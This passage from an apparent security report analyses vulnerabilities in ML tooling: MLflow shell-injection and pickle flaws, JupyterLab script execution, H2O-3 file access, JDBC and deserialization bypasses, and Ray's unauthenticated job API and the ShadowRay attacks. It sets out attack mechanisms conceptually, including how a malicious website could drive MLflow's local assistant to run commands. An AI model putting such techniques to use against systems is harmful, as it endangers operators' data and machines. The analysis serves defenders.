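An administrator who relied on MLflow's release notes could easily have missed both fixes. The notes for 2.10.0 have no security section. They describe the fix for CVE-2024-27133 as correcting an issue with the "card display format" of Recipes, and they omit the fix for CVE-2024-27132. The notes for 2.9.0, by contrast, listed three security patches under their own heading. MLflow's developers may have kept quiet about the fixes to give users time to install them, as developers sometimes do. The advisories, published on 23 February 2024, were therefore the first clear reason to update.

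### Scripts in current JupyterLab

JupyterLab still runs scripts in trusted output, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jupyterlite-Core package* shows in its description of a different flaw. Version 4.5.0 let users copy cells through the computer's clipboard, and each copied cell carried a label that marked its output as trusted or not. JupyterLab accepted this label. If an attacker persuaded someone to paste a cell labelled as trusted, JupyterLab ran the scripts in its output, but if the label was "false", it cleaned the output first. Output from a cell the user has just run also counts as trusted, so an unescaped failure card from an old copy of MLflow would still be dangerous in a recent JupyterLab.

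Cleaning does not always work either. OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026) describes how a stranger's notebook could contain a saved button that cleaning did not remove. JupyterLab allowed buttons in output to name one of its commands, and it ran that command on a click without checking where the button came from. The victim had to click the button but did not have to run a cell.

Other flaws from 2026 put the script outside cell output altogether:

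- An extension for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, displayed file names without escaping them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54527* (2026), a script in a file's name could run when a colleague looked at the record of the file being renamed.
- A specially made picture could run a script if the user opened it in JupyterLab's image viewer and then in a new tab. GitLab's *GHSA-gx64-gj6p-pc4c* (2026) gives the outcome as code execution on the JupyterLab server.
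- JupyterLab turned a line in its translation files, which states how a language forms plurals, into a function and ran it. A malicious language pack could exploit this.

Developers can correct each of these mistakes, like the one in MLflow's failure card, but the mistakes are more serious here than on a page that only displays information. According to OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9*, a script that gets into the page through a flaw in JupyterLab's help pages can run code in open kernels and start a terminal, among other things. The developers fixed that flaw in JupyterLab 4.5.7 and added a setting that turns off commands in buttons and links. Using the setting removes a convenience, but it also closes one route from displayed content to running code.

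MLflow has since added a feature with similar power that is controlled from a web page. Version 3.9.0 introduced an assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands there. It was meant to accept requests only from the same machine, but GitLab's MLflow list describes how a malicious website open in the user's browser could bypass this restriction, give the assistant full access and have it run commands. Checking where requests come from is an ordinary fix, but the assistant will still be able to run commands because that is its purpose.

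### What XSSGuard blocks

JFrog addressed the notebook problem with XSSGuard, a free extension for JupyterLab. It puts the HTML output of each code cell into a sandboxed *iframe*, a separate page displayed inside the main one that cannot access the page around it. The script in MLflow's failure card would still run and "marker" would appear in the log, but the script could not reach the button that adds a cell, so it could not run Python.

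This provides the separation that the user in the 2022 bug report expected, and it works regardless of which library failed to escape its text. However, it protects only the output of code cells. Judging by its description, it would not have stopped the scripts in Git file names or pictures, which appear in other parts of JupyterLab. It also does not restrict a Recipe's own Python files, which run in the kernel from the start. A script inside the frame could still display something misleading, such as a fake password prompt.

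The extension may not be ready for general use. The *jupyterlab-xssguard* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives JupyterLab 4.0.0 as the minimum version and warns that the extension is experimental and "not for production use". A later copy of the description at Socket, a company that checks software packages, omits the warning, but this is only weak evidence that the extension has matured. The extension might also break interactive charts that need to communicate with the surrounding page, which is presumably one reason JupyterLab does not isolate all output by default.

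### A command and an address

MLflow Projects pass text to the *shell*, the program that carries out typed commands. On Linux, MLflow calls `bash -c` with a line of text, which the shell executes. MLflow has used this call both for commands and for text that was not meant to be run as a command.

A Project's main file, `MLproject`, contains one or more *entry points*, each with a command. For the taxi-fare model it might be:

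```
name: taxi-fares
entry_points:
  main:
    command: "python train.py"
```

When a colleague who has the project directory runs `mlflow run .`, MLflow passes the author's command to the shell. If that command were `echo marker`, the colleague would see "marker" on the screen. HiddenLayer reported this as CVE-2024-37061, a code injection flaw present since version 1.11.0, and scored it 8.8. GitLab lists the cause as "unfiltered input".

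Filtering commands would probably not prevent this attack. If MLflow accepted only commands that start a Python file, the attacker could put the hostile code in `train.py` and use `python train.py`, the same command as in the harmless example. To stop that, MLflow would have to work out which training programs are harmful, which it cannot do by checking the command line. The danger is inherent in the feature, because MLflow did what the colleague asked when it ran the Project's program. It is still a real danger for anyone who thinks of a Project as a set of files to try out.

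MLflow can serve models through MLServer, an alternative prediction server, if the user turns on the `enable_mlserver` option. To start MLServer, MLflow built a command line that included the model's address and passed that line to `bash -c`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0596* (2026) reports that MLflow did not escape the address first, so the shell would interpret any special characters in it. If the address contained a dollar sign followed by a command in parentheses, the shell would run that command and insert its output into the line before starting MLServer.

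Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mlflow package* (2026) shows that a folder's name is enough to make MLflow run a command. In its demonstration, a program picks the first folder in a directory whose name begins with "model" and passes it to MLflow to serve. The folder's name includes a command that writes the date to a file. The program that picks the folder has no mistake in it, and the folder doesn't need to contain a model.

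An address is meant to locate files, so MLflow can quote it to make the shell treat every character literally, and every legitimate address will still work. The developers fixed the flaw in version 3.9.0 without removing any features.

GitLab scores this flaw at 9.6 and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0596* (2026) at 7.8. GitLab assumes that the attacker needs no account and no help from a user. But in the situation both entries describe, a highly privileged service serves models from a directory where less privileged users can write. Such an attacker already has some access, so 7.8 seems closer. They could also place a malicious model in the same directory and wait for the server to load it. Putting the attack in the folder name, however, gets past defences that check only the model's contents, such as a scanner or a rule that the server may load only safe formats.

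MLflow's developers made the same mistake elsewhere. A model's `python_env.yaml` file lists the packages the model needs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026) describes how MLflow copied entries from this list into a shell command when it prepared a container to serve the model. MLflow's commands for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, also copied the name of a container image into a shell command.

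| Text given to the shell | What it is for | Would escaping it keep the feature? | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command in an `MLproject` file | Running a program | No, the text has to work as a command | None |
| Model address | Finding the model's files | Yes | 3.9.0 |
| Package list in `python_env.yaml` | Naming packages to install | Yes | 3.8.1 or 3.8.2 |
| Container name for SageMaker | Naming a container image | Yes | 3.7.0 |

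It is unclear which version fixed the package list, because GitLab gives 3.8.2 but MLflow's notes for 3.8.1 already include a security fix for command injection through malicious models. Versions 3.9.0 and later contain the fix in either case and also correct the model address.

### Recipe cards and pickle

HiddenLayer's 2024 report included one more Recipes vulnerability, CVE-2024-37060. MLflow could save a card with pickle and read it back with `BaseCard.load`, so a malicious card could run code just as a pickled model can. HiddenLayer scored the vulnerability 8.8 and listed MLflow versions from 1.27.0 onward as affected.

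`BaseCard.load` is unsafe, but HiddenLayer's example does not show that it gives an attacker anything new. The example is a Project containing a malicious pickled card, a Python script, and an `MLproject` file whose command runs the script. The script runs one step of a Recipe and then calls `BaseCard.load` on the card. By then the attacker's script is already running on the victim's machine and could do directly whatever the card does, so the example demonstrates CVE-2024-37061 again with an extra step.

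The example would be more convincing if MLflow opened the card by itself, in a Recipe whose Python files were all harmless. This may have been possible. When `BaseCard.load` is given a directory instead of a file, it looks there for a card with a standard name, which suggests that MLflow reopened saved cards in normal use. An attacker who could plant a card in that directory would then not need a script. HiddenLayer does not demonstrate this. GitLab's summary describes a "maliciously crafted Recipe" but omits that the published example depends on a script from the attacker.

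If MLflow had stored cards in a format that holds only data, that would have blocked any attack through planted cards, but the script in HiddenLayer's example would still have run.

### The removal of Recipes

MLflow's developers removed Recipes completely in version 3.0. The release guide says they had already deprecated the feature as they "refocused on core MLflow functionality" and on more modern ways of working. The guide does not mention security, and it gives similar reasons for other removals in the same release, such as falling use of the fastai model flavor. There is therefore little reason to think they removed Recipes in response to JFrog or HiddenLayer.

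Removing Recipes still affected security, because version 3.0 no longer contains the code that read pickled cards or the cards that once displayed unescaped text. Teams that depended on Recipes had a reason to stay on version 2, where 2.10.0 fixes the two scripting flaws but keeps the pickled cards. For teams willing to move, the guide recommends using MLflow's tracking and registry directly or trying MLflow Projects, which still runs whatever command the author wrote in the `MLproject` file.

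## The H2O AutoML server

H2O-3 is an open-source server that trains machine-learning models with little programming. Its AutoML (automated machine learning) feature trains many models on the same data and ranks them. A data scientist could load the taxi records, name the fare column and pick a model from the top of the list, without writing any training steps. H2O-3 had more than 500,000 downloads a month, according to *H2O Exposes Entire Filesystem* by huntr, a site that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software.

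Most of the attacks on MLflow need a victim to load a model or run a project. An H2O server carries out requests it receives over a network, including requests to read files and import models, so an attacker who can reach it may not need a victim to do anything.

### Who can reach the server

The server has a web port, 54321 by default. The browser interface, called Flow, and users' Python and R programs all send their requests to this port.

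Python users usually start H2O by calling `h2o.init()`. According to *Starting H2O-3*, H2O.ai's start-up guide, only the local machine can then connect, unless the user changes the `bind_to_localhost` setting. Users also commonly download the server and run `java -jar h2o.jar`. huntr found that a server started this way accepts connections from every computer on the network. All login options are off by default, so the server doesn't ask for a password either.

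huntr also tried adding `-ip 127.0.0.1`, the address by which a computer refers to itself, and the server stayed open to the network. That option appears to tell H2O which address the machine has, not who may connect. A different option, `web_ip`, controls the web port. Since version 3.46.0.1, H2O has printed a warning that it is listening on all addresses if the user doesn't set `web_ip`, but the start-up guide leaves this option out of its list.

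A local-only server blocks connections from other computers but not from other users of the same machine, who could connect to the port and use H2O with the permissions of whoever started it. H2O.ai's *Getting started* instructions warn that "By default, this setup is open" and refer users to its security guidelines.

### Reading and overwriting files

H2O has to read files in order to train on them. A user gives the server a path, and the server opens the file. Amic, Legras and David (2021), in *Multiple vulnerabilities in H2O ≤ 3.32.1.3*, showed that the path could lead anywhere. The three worked for Synacktiv, a security firm, and had come across an H2O server during an assessment. They demonstrated the problem with `/etc/shadow`, the Linux file that holds users' scrambled passwords:

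1. They asked H2O to import the file as if it were a dataset.
2. They asked H2O to work out the file's format. The reply included a preview with the first ten lines.
3. They had H2O convert the file into a table and displayed all 24 rows.

Ordinary users can't open this file, but the test server was running as root, the Linux account with full rights. H2O also suggests file names as a user types a path, so an attacker can list the contents of any directory the server can read.

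Amic and colleagues wrote that H2O's import function reads files "by design", and they objected that it doesn't limit where those files can be located. H2O.ai could not remove file reading without making the server useless, but it could restrict it to a data directory, as the researchers recommended. They also wanted the documentation to discourage people from running H2O as root.

huntr found the same weaknesses in version 3.42.0.1, along with a third. H2O can export a table to a file, and the user could choose any path for it, including that of an existing file. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-350* (2026), the description of this flaw notes that the attacker controls the contents only partly. In a CSV export, for example, H2O puts the data in quotation marks and begins the file with "C1", a column name. An attacker could destroy files or replace a training dataset, but would struggle to write a working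 program.

huntr suspected that one of H2O's many other export functions might write an attacker's text unchanged. Someone could then add their own key to the file that controls remote logins, and so turn a file export into remote code execution. Researchers did find more ways to write files. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8616* (2025) describes one in the function that exports a model's details. Another list of H2O flaws, *h2oai/h2o-3*, includes CVE-2024-5986 under the title "Remote Arbitrary File Write with Arbitrary Data", which sounds like the kind of flaw huntr was looking for.

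H2O.ai responded with a file-access filter, which it announced in *H2O Release 3.46*. By default, the filter blocks five system directories, including `/etc`, and any path containing a name that starts with a dot. That covers `/etc/shadow` and the hidden directory where people usually keep their SSH keys. In Java's usual glob syntax, a single asterisk doesn't match files in subdirectories, so administrators should test whether the default `/etc/*` protects everything below `/etc`.

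The filter blocks a list of locations, although Amic and colleagues had proposed allowing only permitted ones. With the default list, H2O can still read or overwrite a colleague's taxi records in `/data` if the operating system allows it. H2O.ai could hardly block such directories for everyone, because many users keep their training data there. An administrator who knows where the data is can set a stricter pattern.

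### Addresses that configure a database driver

H2O can also import a table from a database. The user types a connection address in the format of JDBC, Java's standard interface to databases, such as `jdbc:mysql://dbserver:3306/taxis` for the taxi records. The address can also include settings for the *driver*, the library that communicates with one type of database, and some of those settings are powerful.

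Amic and colleagues used a MySQL setting that lets a database server request a file from the program connecting to it, in this case H2O. The attacker runs a fake database, gives H2O its address with the setting turned on, and receives a file from the H2O machine. The attack requires a MySQL driver on the H2O server. In 2021, the researchers advised H2O.ai to check addresses for dangerous settings.

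The weakness received its own CVE three years later. NVD's *CVE-2024-45758 Detail* covers versions through 3.46.0.4 and lists file reads, deserialization attacks and command execution among the results. H2O then began to reject dangerous settings, but researchers kept finding ways around the checks.

| CVE | What an attacker could do | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-45758 | Supply any address and settings | Through 3.46.0.4 |
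| CVE-2024-10553 | Supply an address when importing a table or saving one to Hive, a data-storage system | 3.46.0.4 |
| CVE-2025-6544 | Get forbidden settings past the check by encoding them twice | Through 3.46.0.7 |
| CVE-2026-3960 | Use PostgreSQL settings, because the check covered only MySQL | Through 3.46.0.9 |

Web addresses can represent a special character by a code, and they can encode that code again. If a check decodes the text only once and a later step decodes it again, a forbidden setting that was encoded twice can pass the check and reach the driver. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-349* (2026) lists double encoding as one way past H2O's check in CVE-2025-6544.

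The PostgreSQL bypass didn't need a disguise. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-3960* (2026) explains, an attacker could switch the address from MySQL to PostgreSQL, whose driver has its own dangerous settings. One names a Java class for the driver to use when it opens a connection, and another passes text to that class, so an attacker who names a suitable class can run code. H2O.ai added the PostgreSQL settings to its forbidden list in March 2026, according to the *Release notes for 3.46.0.10* (2026), about six weeks before the CVE appeared.

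This exposure is a bug, even though the series of fixes has been incomplete. H2O could ask for the server's name, port and database separately and build the address itself with only the settings it needs, and users could still import tables. A list of forbidden settings, by contrast, has to anticipate every dangerous option of every driver, including drivers an administrator installs later.

Vulnerability databases disagree about which version fixes CVE-2024-10553. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-351* (2026) lists 3.46.0.6, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-10553* (2025) lists 3.47.0. H2O.ai's stable releases in 2026 still belong to the 3.46 series, so an administrator who waited for 3.47.0 would have gone without the fix. An entry for a related flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-8862* (2024), places H2O's connection function in a file path that belongs to D-Tale, a different product. Anyone using these addresses in H2O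 needs version 3.46.0.10 or later, regardless of the versions listed in the earlier entries.

### A model written as Java source

H2O users can save a trained model in three formats. Suppose the taxi-fare model is a decision tree, which predicts a fare through a series of questions about the trip.

- A *MOJO* (Model Object, Optimized) is a zip file that holds a description of the tree and its numbers. H2O's own code reads them and calculates the fare.
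- A *POJO* (Plain Old Java Object) is Java source code. The tree becomes a set of instructions such as "if the distance is over five kilometres, go to the next question".
- A binary model uses *Iced*, H2O's internal format for moving objects between the machines of a cluster.

huntr's researchers added a command to a POJO and found that the model still made its normal predictions. They didn't think this endangered the server, because they believed that users couldn't upload POJOs to it. Converting the POJO to a MOJO removed the added command. An attacker could still email the file to an engineer, who might run it.

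They were wrong about the upload, since huntr itself issued CVE-2023-6016 in November 2023 for remote code execution through POJO import. According to H2O.ai's description of its later fix, the functions `import_mojo` and `upload_mojo` also accepted POJOs automatically. A researcher looking for a function with "POJO" in its name could easily have missed this, and a user could have imported a program while thinking the function handled only data.

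The weakness is inherent in the POJO format because H2O has to compile and run a POJO to get a prediction, which also runs any other code its author added. H2O.ai could try to accept only source code that performs the arithmetic of a decision tree, but that would mean designing a restricted model language, and the MOJO format already serves that purpose. Accepting POJOs through functions named after MOJO was a separate mistake that H2O.ai could correct.

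Version 3.46.0.1 made the server refuse POJOs unless an administrator turns on a Java property. This removes the feature for most people, but anyone who can export the same model as a MOJO loses little. The same release added MLflow support for H2O's MOJOs and POJOs. A POJO that the H2O server refuses could therefore still reach an organisation's MLflow registry, and any machine that used it for predictions would run its author's code.

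stack.watch's *H2o 3 H2oai H2o 3* lists CVE-2026-8752, a May 2026 access control flaw in SetProperty, a function in H2O's internal command language, Rapids. If SetProperty can change the property that blocks POJOs, someone with access to the server could turn the import back on. Administrators should check whether it can before they rely on the switch.

### A binary model with unrestricted classes

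In CVE-2024-6960, JFrog found a way to run code through the Iced format. A binary model includes a map of *hyperparameters*, the settings that someone chooses before training, such as the number of trees or their maximum depth. JFrog traced what happens to this map during an import:

1. A user imports the model through Flow or a program, and H2O recognises the Iced format from the first two bytes of the file.
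2. H2O reaches the hyperparameter map, which the file stores in Java's own serialized form.
3. H2O passes those bytes to `ObjectInputStream`, Java's standard tool for deserialization.
4. Java reads the names of classes from the bytes and creates objects of those classes. Some classes run their own code at this point.

Unlike Python with cloudpickle, Java doesn't take new code from the file, so the attacker can only use classes that are already on the server. But the attacker can combine some ordinary library classes into a *gadget chain*, a sequence that runs a command. JFrog's *H2O Model Deserialization RCE* (2024) reports that a public tool can build a suitable chain from Commons BeanUtils, a widely used Java library.

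H2O could keep Iced and remove this danger by permitting only the classes a hyperparameter map needs and rejecting everything else, much as a restricted pickle reader does. The map mostly needs numbers, text and lists, perhaps with a few of H2O's own types, so hardly any legitimate model should be affected. Amic and colleagues had already recommended such a check in 2021, with a code example that used a free Apache library.

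They had found unsafe deserialization in a different part of H2O, which received data for XGBoost, a method for building decision trees. No ready-made gadget chain worked, so they adapted one that used Jython, a version of Python for Java. H2O included Jython by default but barely used it. Removing Jython would have stopped their attack but not JFrog's, which used another library. A list of permitted classes would stop both attacks, because both chains need classes that don't belong in the data.

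H2O.ai fixed the XGBoost flaw in version 3.32.1.6 by switching to H2O's regular serialization, presumably Iced. However, Amic and colleagues had also named a second function that deserialized data without checks, `javaSerializeReadPojo`. (Despite its name, it isn't the importer for POJO models.) This function was still vulnerable three years later, and JFrog traced its 2024 attack to it.

huntr came close to finding it in between. Its researchers called binary models the most likely target for code injection but ran out of time before they got an attack to work. So they suspected the right weakness in Iced and missed the simpler one in POJO import.

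| | MOJO | POJO | Binary model (Iced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | A description and trained numbers | Java source code | H2O objects, some in Java's serialized form |
| Does using it require running the author's code? | No | Yes | No |
| Route to an attack | huntr thought one unlikely | Add instructions to the source | Name library classes that together run a command |
| Can H2O keep the format and remove the danger? | Nothing to remove, apart from possible bugs in the reader | No | Yes, with a list of permitted classes |
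| H2O.ai's response | | Import off by default since 3.46.0.1 | No confirmed fix |

Under JFrog's definitions, the Iced flaw deserves a CVE because H2O.ai could fix it. POJO import is harder to classify because the format allows code by definition. But the CVE drew attention to an import route that users had little reason to expect, and H2O.ai then closed that route.

POJO import has much higher severity scores than the Iced flaw, mostly because the scores assume different attackers. GCVE's *CVE-2023-6016* (2023) lists 10.0 from huntr and 9.8 from NVD for POJO import, while JFrog scored the Iced flaw at 7.5. The POJO scores assume that the attacker sends the file straight to an open server, whereas the Iced score assumes that a legitimate user has to import it. But huntr notes that users can also upload binary models remotely, so an attacker could import one on an open server without help,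 and the two flaws would be about equally serious there. Forecasters still expect more attacks through POJO import. GCVE's records put the chance of exploitation in the near future at about 31% for POJO import (as of November 2026) and 0.7% for Iced (as of July).

### Which versions the Iced flaw affects

JFrog's advisory lists every version of H2O as affected and offers no mitigation. GCVE's *CVE-2024-6960* (2024) reproduces the official record, which also has no fixed version. Two other databases disagree:

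- GitLab's *CVE-2024-6960* (2024) lists all versions up to 3.46.0.4, but adds that there is no solution yet.
- Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-37999* (2024) lists only versions before 3.38.0 and recommends upgrading to 3.38.0.

GitLab's limit is probably just the newest version anyone had checked, as with some of the MLflow entries. The advice from Positive Technologies looks wrong, because H2O had already reached the 3.46 series when JFrog published, and JFrog still reported every version as vulnerable.

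A later report is also evidence against a fix in 3.38.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8751* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization in `importBinaryModel` in H2O "up to 7402", apparently a build number. This may be the same weakness under a new identifier. MITRE's *CVE-2026-8751* (2026) shows that VulDB, another vulnerability database, issued the CVE on 17 May 2026. H2O.ai did not respond to the report, according to INCIBE, and an attack is public. It is safest to assume that every version, including 3.46.0.11, the stable release in mid-2026, can run code from a malicious binary model.

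The records for POJO import have the opposite problem, because they don't reflect the switch in 3.46.0.1. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-6016* (2023) still states that there is no vendor fix or workaround, and GCVE's record lists every version up to "latest" as affected. An administrator who trusted these databases could worry about a format that the server now rejects, while believing that upgrading to 3.38.0 had made binary models safe.

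### A personal tool or a shared server

huntr's researchers at first expected to find a warning that H2O should run only on a user's own computer. They accepted that this would make the file features mostly harmless, because the user could already open the same files. They changed their minds when they saw that H2O offers several login systems, which implied to them that H2O.ai had designed the server for more than one user.

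H2O.ai's *Security* documentation describes a different design, in which H2O runs in a secure data centre and each user starts a cluster that nobody else uses. H2O can authenticate users but can't give them different rights, so anyone who logs in has full access. On Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, H2O runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read only what that user can already read.

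In that design, a login keeps strangers out of one person's server. Most of H2O's login options fit this purpose because they let the person who starts the server choose the one user who may connect. The example password file is an exception, since it lists two users. On the whole, the login options are weak evidence for huntr's argument.

H2O.ai's documentation states that only the person who started a cluster can use its web port, but by default, anyone on the network can use a server started with `java -jar h2o.jar`. H2O.ai addresses this gap by assuming that the person who starts H2O will choose the correct security options. A data scientist trying out a low-code tool may not know these options exist.

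There is also evidence that organisations share H2O servers. In its 2026 announcement, *Changes coming to H2O-3 open source*, H2O.ai reports two years of requests about running H2O in commercial production, including requests for role-based access control, which gives users different rights according to their jobs. A company would have little use for this on a server with a single user.

In its main defence, H2O.ai wrote in 2024 that H2O should "always be deployed behind firewalls and in protected clusters" and that many vulnerability reports assume no protection. The maintainers of Ray, covered in the next section, defend their own open service in a similar way. The argument is reasonable for a cluster that only its owner can reach. It also explains some of the CVEs. Seven of the 23 entries in *h2oai/h2o-3* concern denial of service (attacks that make a server unavailable), which H2O.ai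 says it didn't design H2O to withstand.

A company's internal network is rarely that private. In one of huntr's scenarios, an engineer starts H2O on a work laptop, and an intern opens a malicious email attachment. The attacker uses the intern's laptop to search the network for web pages, finds Flow, and takes the engineer's models, data and cloud keys. The company's outer firewall doesn't block the requests because they come from inside the network. A password on the server or a setting that accepts only local connections would have stopped the attacker.

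Network protection is even less effective against a malicious binary model. In JFrog's scenario, an authorised user downloads the model and imports it into their own server, so the code runs even though every connection is legitimate. A single-user cluster may limit the damage to what that user can reach, but only H2O.ai can add the missing check on classes.

### What H2O.ai changed and what remains

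H2O.ai was slow to answer some of these reports. huntr contacted the maintainers several times over several months without a reply. H2O.ai did respond to Amic and colleagues, who first asked for a security contact in June 2021. In July they discussed with the company whether the flaws mattered in the environments it had in mind, and on 10 August they saw a fix for the XGBoost flaw. They then asked repeatedly for permission to publish, got no answer, and published in November 2022.

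H2O.ai later added the kind of warnings huntr had looked for. With version 3.42.0.3, it put a security disclaimer in the documentation and on the download page. With 3.44.0.2, it added a note that its images for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a cluster, don't apply security settings by default.

The security file that accompanied version 3.46.0.10 listed only two known vulnerabilities, both of medium severity and both in third-party libraries. H2O.ai had compiled the list from its security scans and explained why neither vulnerability affects H2O. The file omitted CVE-2024-6960, which is in H2O's own code and has no confirmed fix, so a user could conclude from the file that no serious vulnerabilities remained.

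In its 2026 announcement, H2O.ai promised to release fixes for the open-source version as soon as they are ready if a flaw is critical or attackers are already exploiting it. Other security fixes will follow the normal release schedule. The Iced flaw's score of 7.5 is high rather than critical, so its fix may have to wait for a scheduled release.

The company also plans to move several components from the open-source version to a commercial product, H2O-3 Secure, starting with version 3.46.0.12. One of them is the MOJO runtime, which makes predictions from MOJO files. Older releases will remain available, so a team can keep using the free runtime by staying on 3.46.0.11, but it will miss any security fixes in later open-source versions.

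## Pipeline services that accept jobs without a login

A pipeline or job service receives a program from a user and runs it on the organisation's machines. A data scientist might write the training script for the taxi-fare model on a laptop and send it to a cluster. The service finds a free machine, starts the script and records its output. An attacker who reaches an open H2O server still has to find a request that leads to running code, but on an open job service they only have to submit a job. The security of the service therefore depends mainly on who can submit jobs.

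In 2024, JFrog found that many platforms with pipelines either had no login or expected users to set one up separately. By default, anyone with network access to Seldon Core, or to the open-source pipeline tools MLRun and Metaflow, could run code on the platform. These defaults may have changed since.

Users of these platforms could keep them on a completely trusted network or put them behind a *reverse proxy*, a server that receives each request first and passes on only the ones it approves. JFrog thought few would do either, because many people install a platform on their local network and assume it has a login. JFrog did not survey users to check this, but attacks on Ray, another open service, show that many operators left it unprotected.

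### How Ray runs a job

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. Anyscale, a company that also sells a hosted version, maintains it. Ray's job interface shares a web port, 8265 by default, with its dashboard. Submitting the taxi-fare script works like this:

1. The data scientist's computer sends a web request to the cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others. The request includes a command, such as `python train.py`.
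2. Ray runs the command on the cluster.
3. The script can ask Ray to run parts of its work on the other machines.
4. Ray keeps the output and any error messages in the job's history, which people can read in the dashboard.

Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who sent a request, so anyone who could reach its port could submit a job.

According to Ray's *Security* page, Ray relies heavily on cloudpickle, the format behind many of MLflow's loading flaws, to pass Python objects around. Someone who could send such an object to one of the machines could run code without submitting a job, so a login that covered only the job interface would not have stopped them.

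### Anyscale's case against the CVE

In late 2023, the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerns the missing login on the job interface.

Anyscale explained its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), two days after the CVE appeared. It called the reported issues bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because Ray is designed to provide remote code execution "as-a-service". For example, one of the fixed bugs let someone run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address, but anyone able to do that could also have run the same code by submitting it as a job.

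That reasoning is sound only while Ray has no login. It resembles the objection to HiddenLayer's pickled Recipe card, where the attacker's script was already running. Once the job interface requires a credential, a bug that runs code without one lets an attacker bypass the login.

Anyscale placed Ray's security boundary outside the cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines away from it. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect network security. That is a weak reason to leave out a login, since Anyscale could instead explain what a login can't do. Anyscale partly accepted this, since it promised authentication in a future release as an additional layer of defence. Oligo Security, a firm that sells protection for running software, gives the more practical reason that adding authorization was complex and could break existing installations.

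JFrog called the requirement for a strictly controlled network unreasonable because very few people who install Ray can enforce it. Some large companies probably can, but a research group that rents a few cloud machines may have no one assigned to check the firewall.

The dispute also made the problem harder to notice. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed CVEs and that OSV did not list this one at first. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still has the "disputed" label and names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although other versions had the same open interface.

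### The first attacks

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting jobs to open Ray clusters for at least seven months. It named the campaign ShadowRay. The oldest attack it found dated from 5 September 2023, 12 weeks before the CVE was published, so at least some attackers had found the open interface without relying on the CVE.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors and dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo's report came out in March 2024, so the end date is not good evidence that the attacks stopped then.

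Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 315 affected hosts on 28 March in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). These figures may be compatible, because a cluster can have many machines but only one dashboard open to the internet.

Many attackers wanted to use the hardware. Most of the compromised clusters that Oligo reported contained either cryptocurrency miners or *reverse shells*, connections from the victim's machine that give the attacker a live command line. Oligo roughly estimated that the affected machines and computing power could be worth almost a billion dollars, but this figure does not measure the victims' losses.

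The attackers could also reach a lot of sensitive information:

- **Passwords.** Job histories showed that attackers had successfully displayed `/etc/shadow`, the same file of scrambled passwords that researchers read through H2O.
- **Databases and cloud accounts.** Oligo found production database passwords and access to cloud services. Many clusters ran as root.
- **Other machines.** Some clusters held private SSH keys, which could give an attacker access to more machines.
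- **Outside services.** There were access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and Hugging Face. With a Hugging Face token, an attacker could replace the company's published models with malicious ones.

The evidence of theft is strongest for the passwords, because the commands were in the job histories. Oligo showed that attackers could have taken many of the other items, but not that they did.

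Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, but did not yet add a login. The tool has an outside server try to connect to the ports Ray uses. It can miss an open cluster if the network forwards traffic from a different port, and it can't detect whether an open port requires a login. It still helped operators who didn't know their dashboard was public.

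### The purpose, the missing check and the address

The attacks depended on Ray running submitted code, accepting jobs without a login, and listening at an address that outsiders could reach. Each of these conditions has a different remedy.

Ray is designed to run the code users submit, and it does not check whether that code runs a training experiment or installs malware. An update that stopped Ray from running users' code would make it useless.

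Ray's developers could fix the problem of accepting jobs without a login by requiring a credential, and legitimate users could still submit jobs. This is the part that fits JFrog's label of an implementation vulnerability.

The operator chooses which address Ray's dashboard listens on, though Ray's instructions influence the choice. According to Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*, the default is the local address, 127.0.0.1, so Oligo's statement that the dashboard "always" listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's network interfaces, seems to be wrong in general. Oligo was right that common ways of deploying Ray change the default. In a Docker container, for example, the user has to set the address, and Ray's documentation gives 0.0.0.0 as the example. Oligo also found that Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting.

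A firewall may still block outside connections to a cluster that listens on 0.0.0.0. But someone who copies the example and then forwards the port to view the dashboard from home can accidentally make the cluster public.

Keeping Ray on a local address did not always protect it either. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains on Anyscale's behalf how a web page could attack a copy of Ray on a developer's own laptop:

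1. The developer visits a malicious page, or an ordinary page that displays a malicious advertisement.
2. The attacker makes the page's web address point to the developer's own machine, a technique called *DNS rebinding*. The browser now treats Ray's port as part of the attacker's website and lets the page send requests to it.
3. Ray checks a label in each request that identifies the program sending it. It rejects labels that start with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels normally do.
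4. In Firefox and Safari, a script can change this label, so the page gets past the check and submits a job.

The attack did not work in Chrome, which did not let scripts change the label. Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the check with better controls on requests from web pages. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

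Anyscale accepted this CVE, although a stranger gets Ray to run a command in both this attack and CVE-2023-48022. This attack works even if the developer followed Anyscale's advice and kept the port closed to other machines. A login would have stopped both attacks, because the malicious page could neither read nor guess the credential.

### The attacks resume

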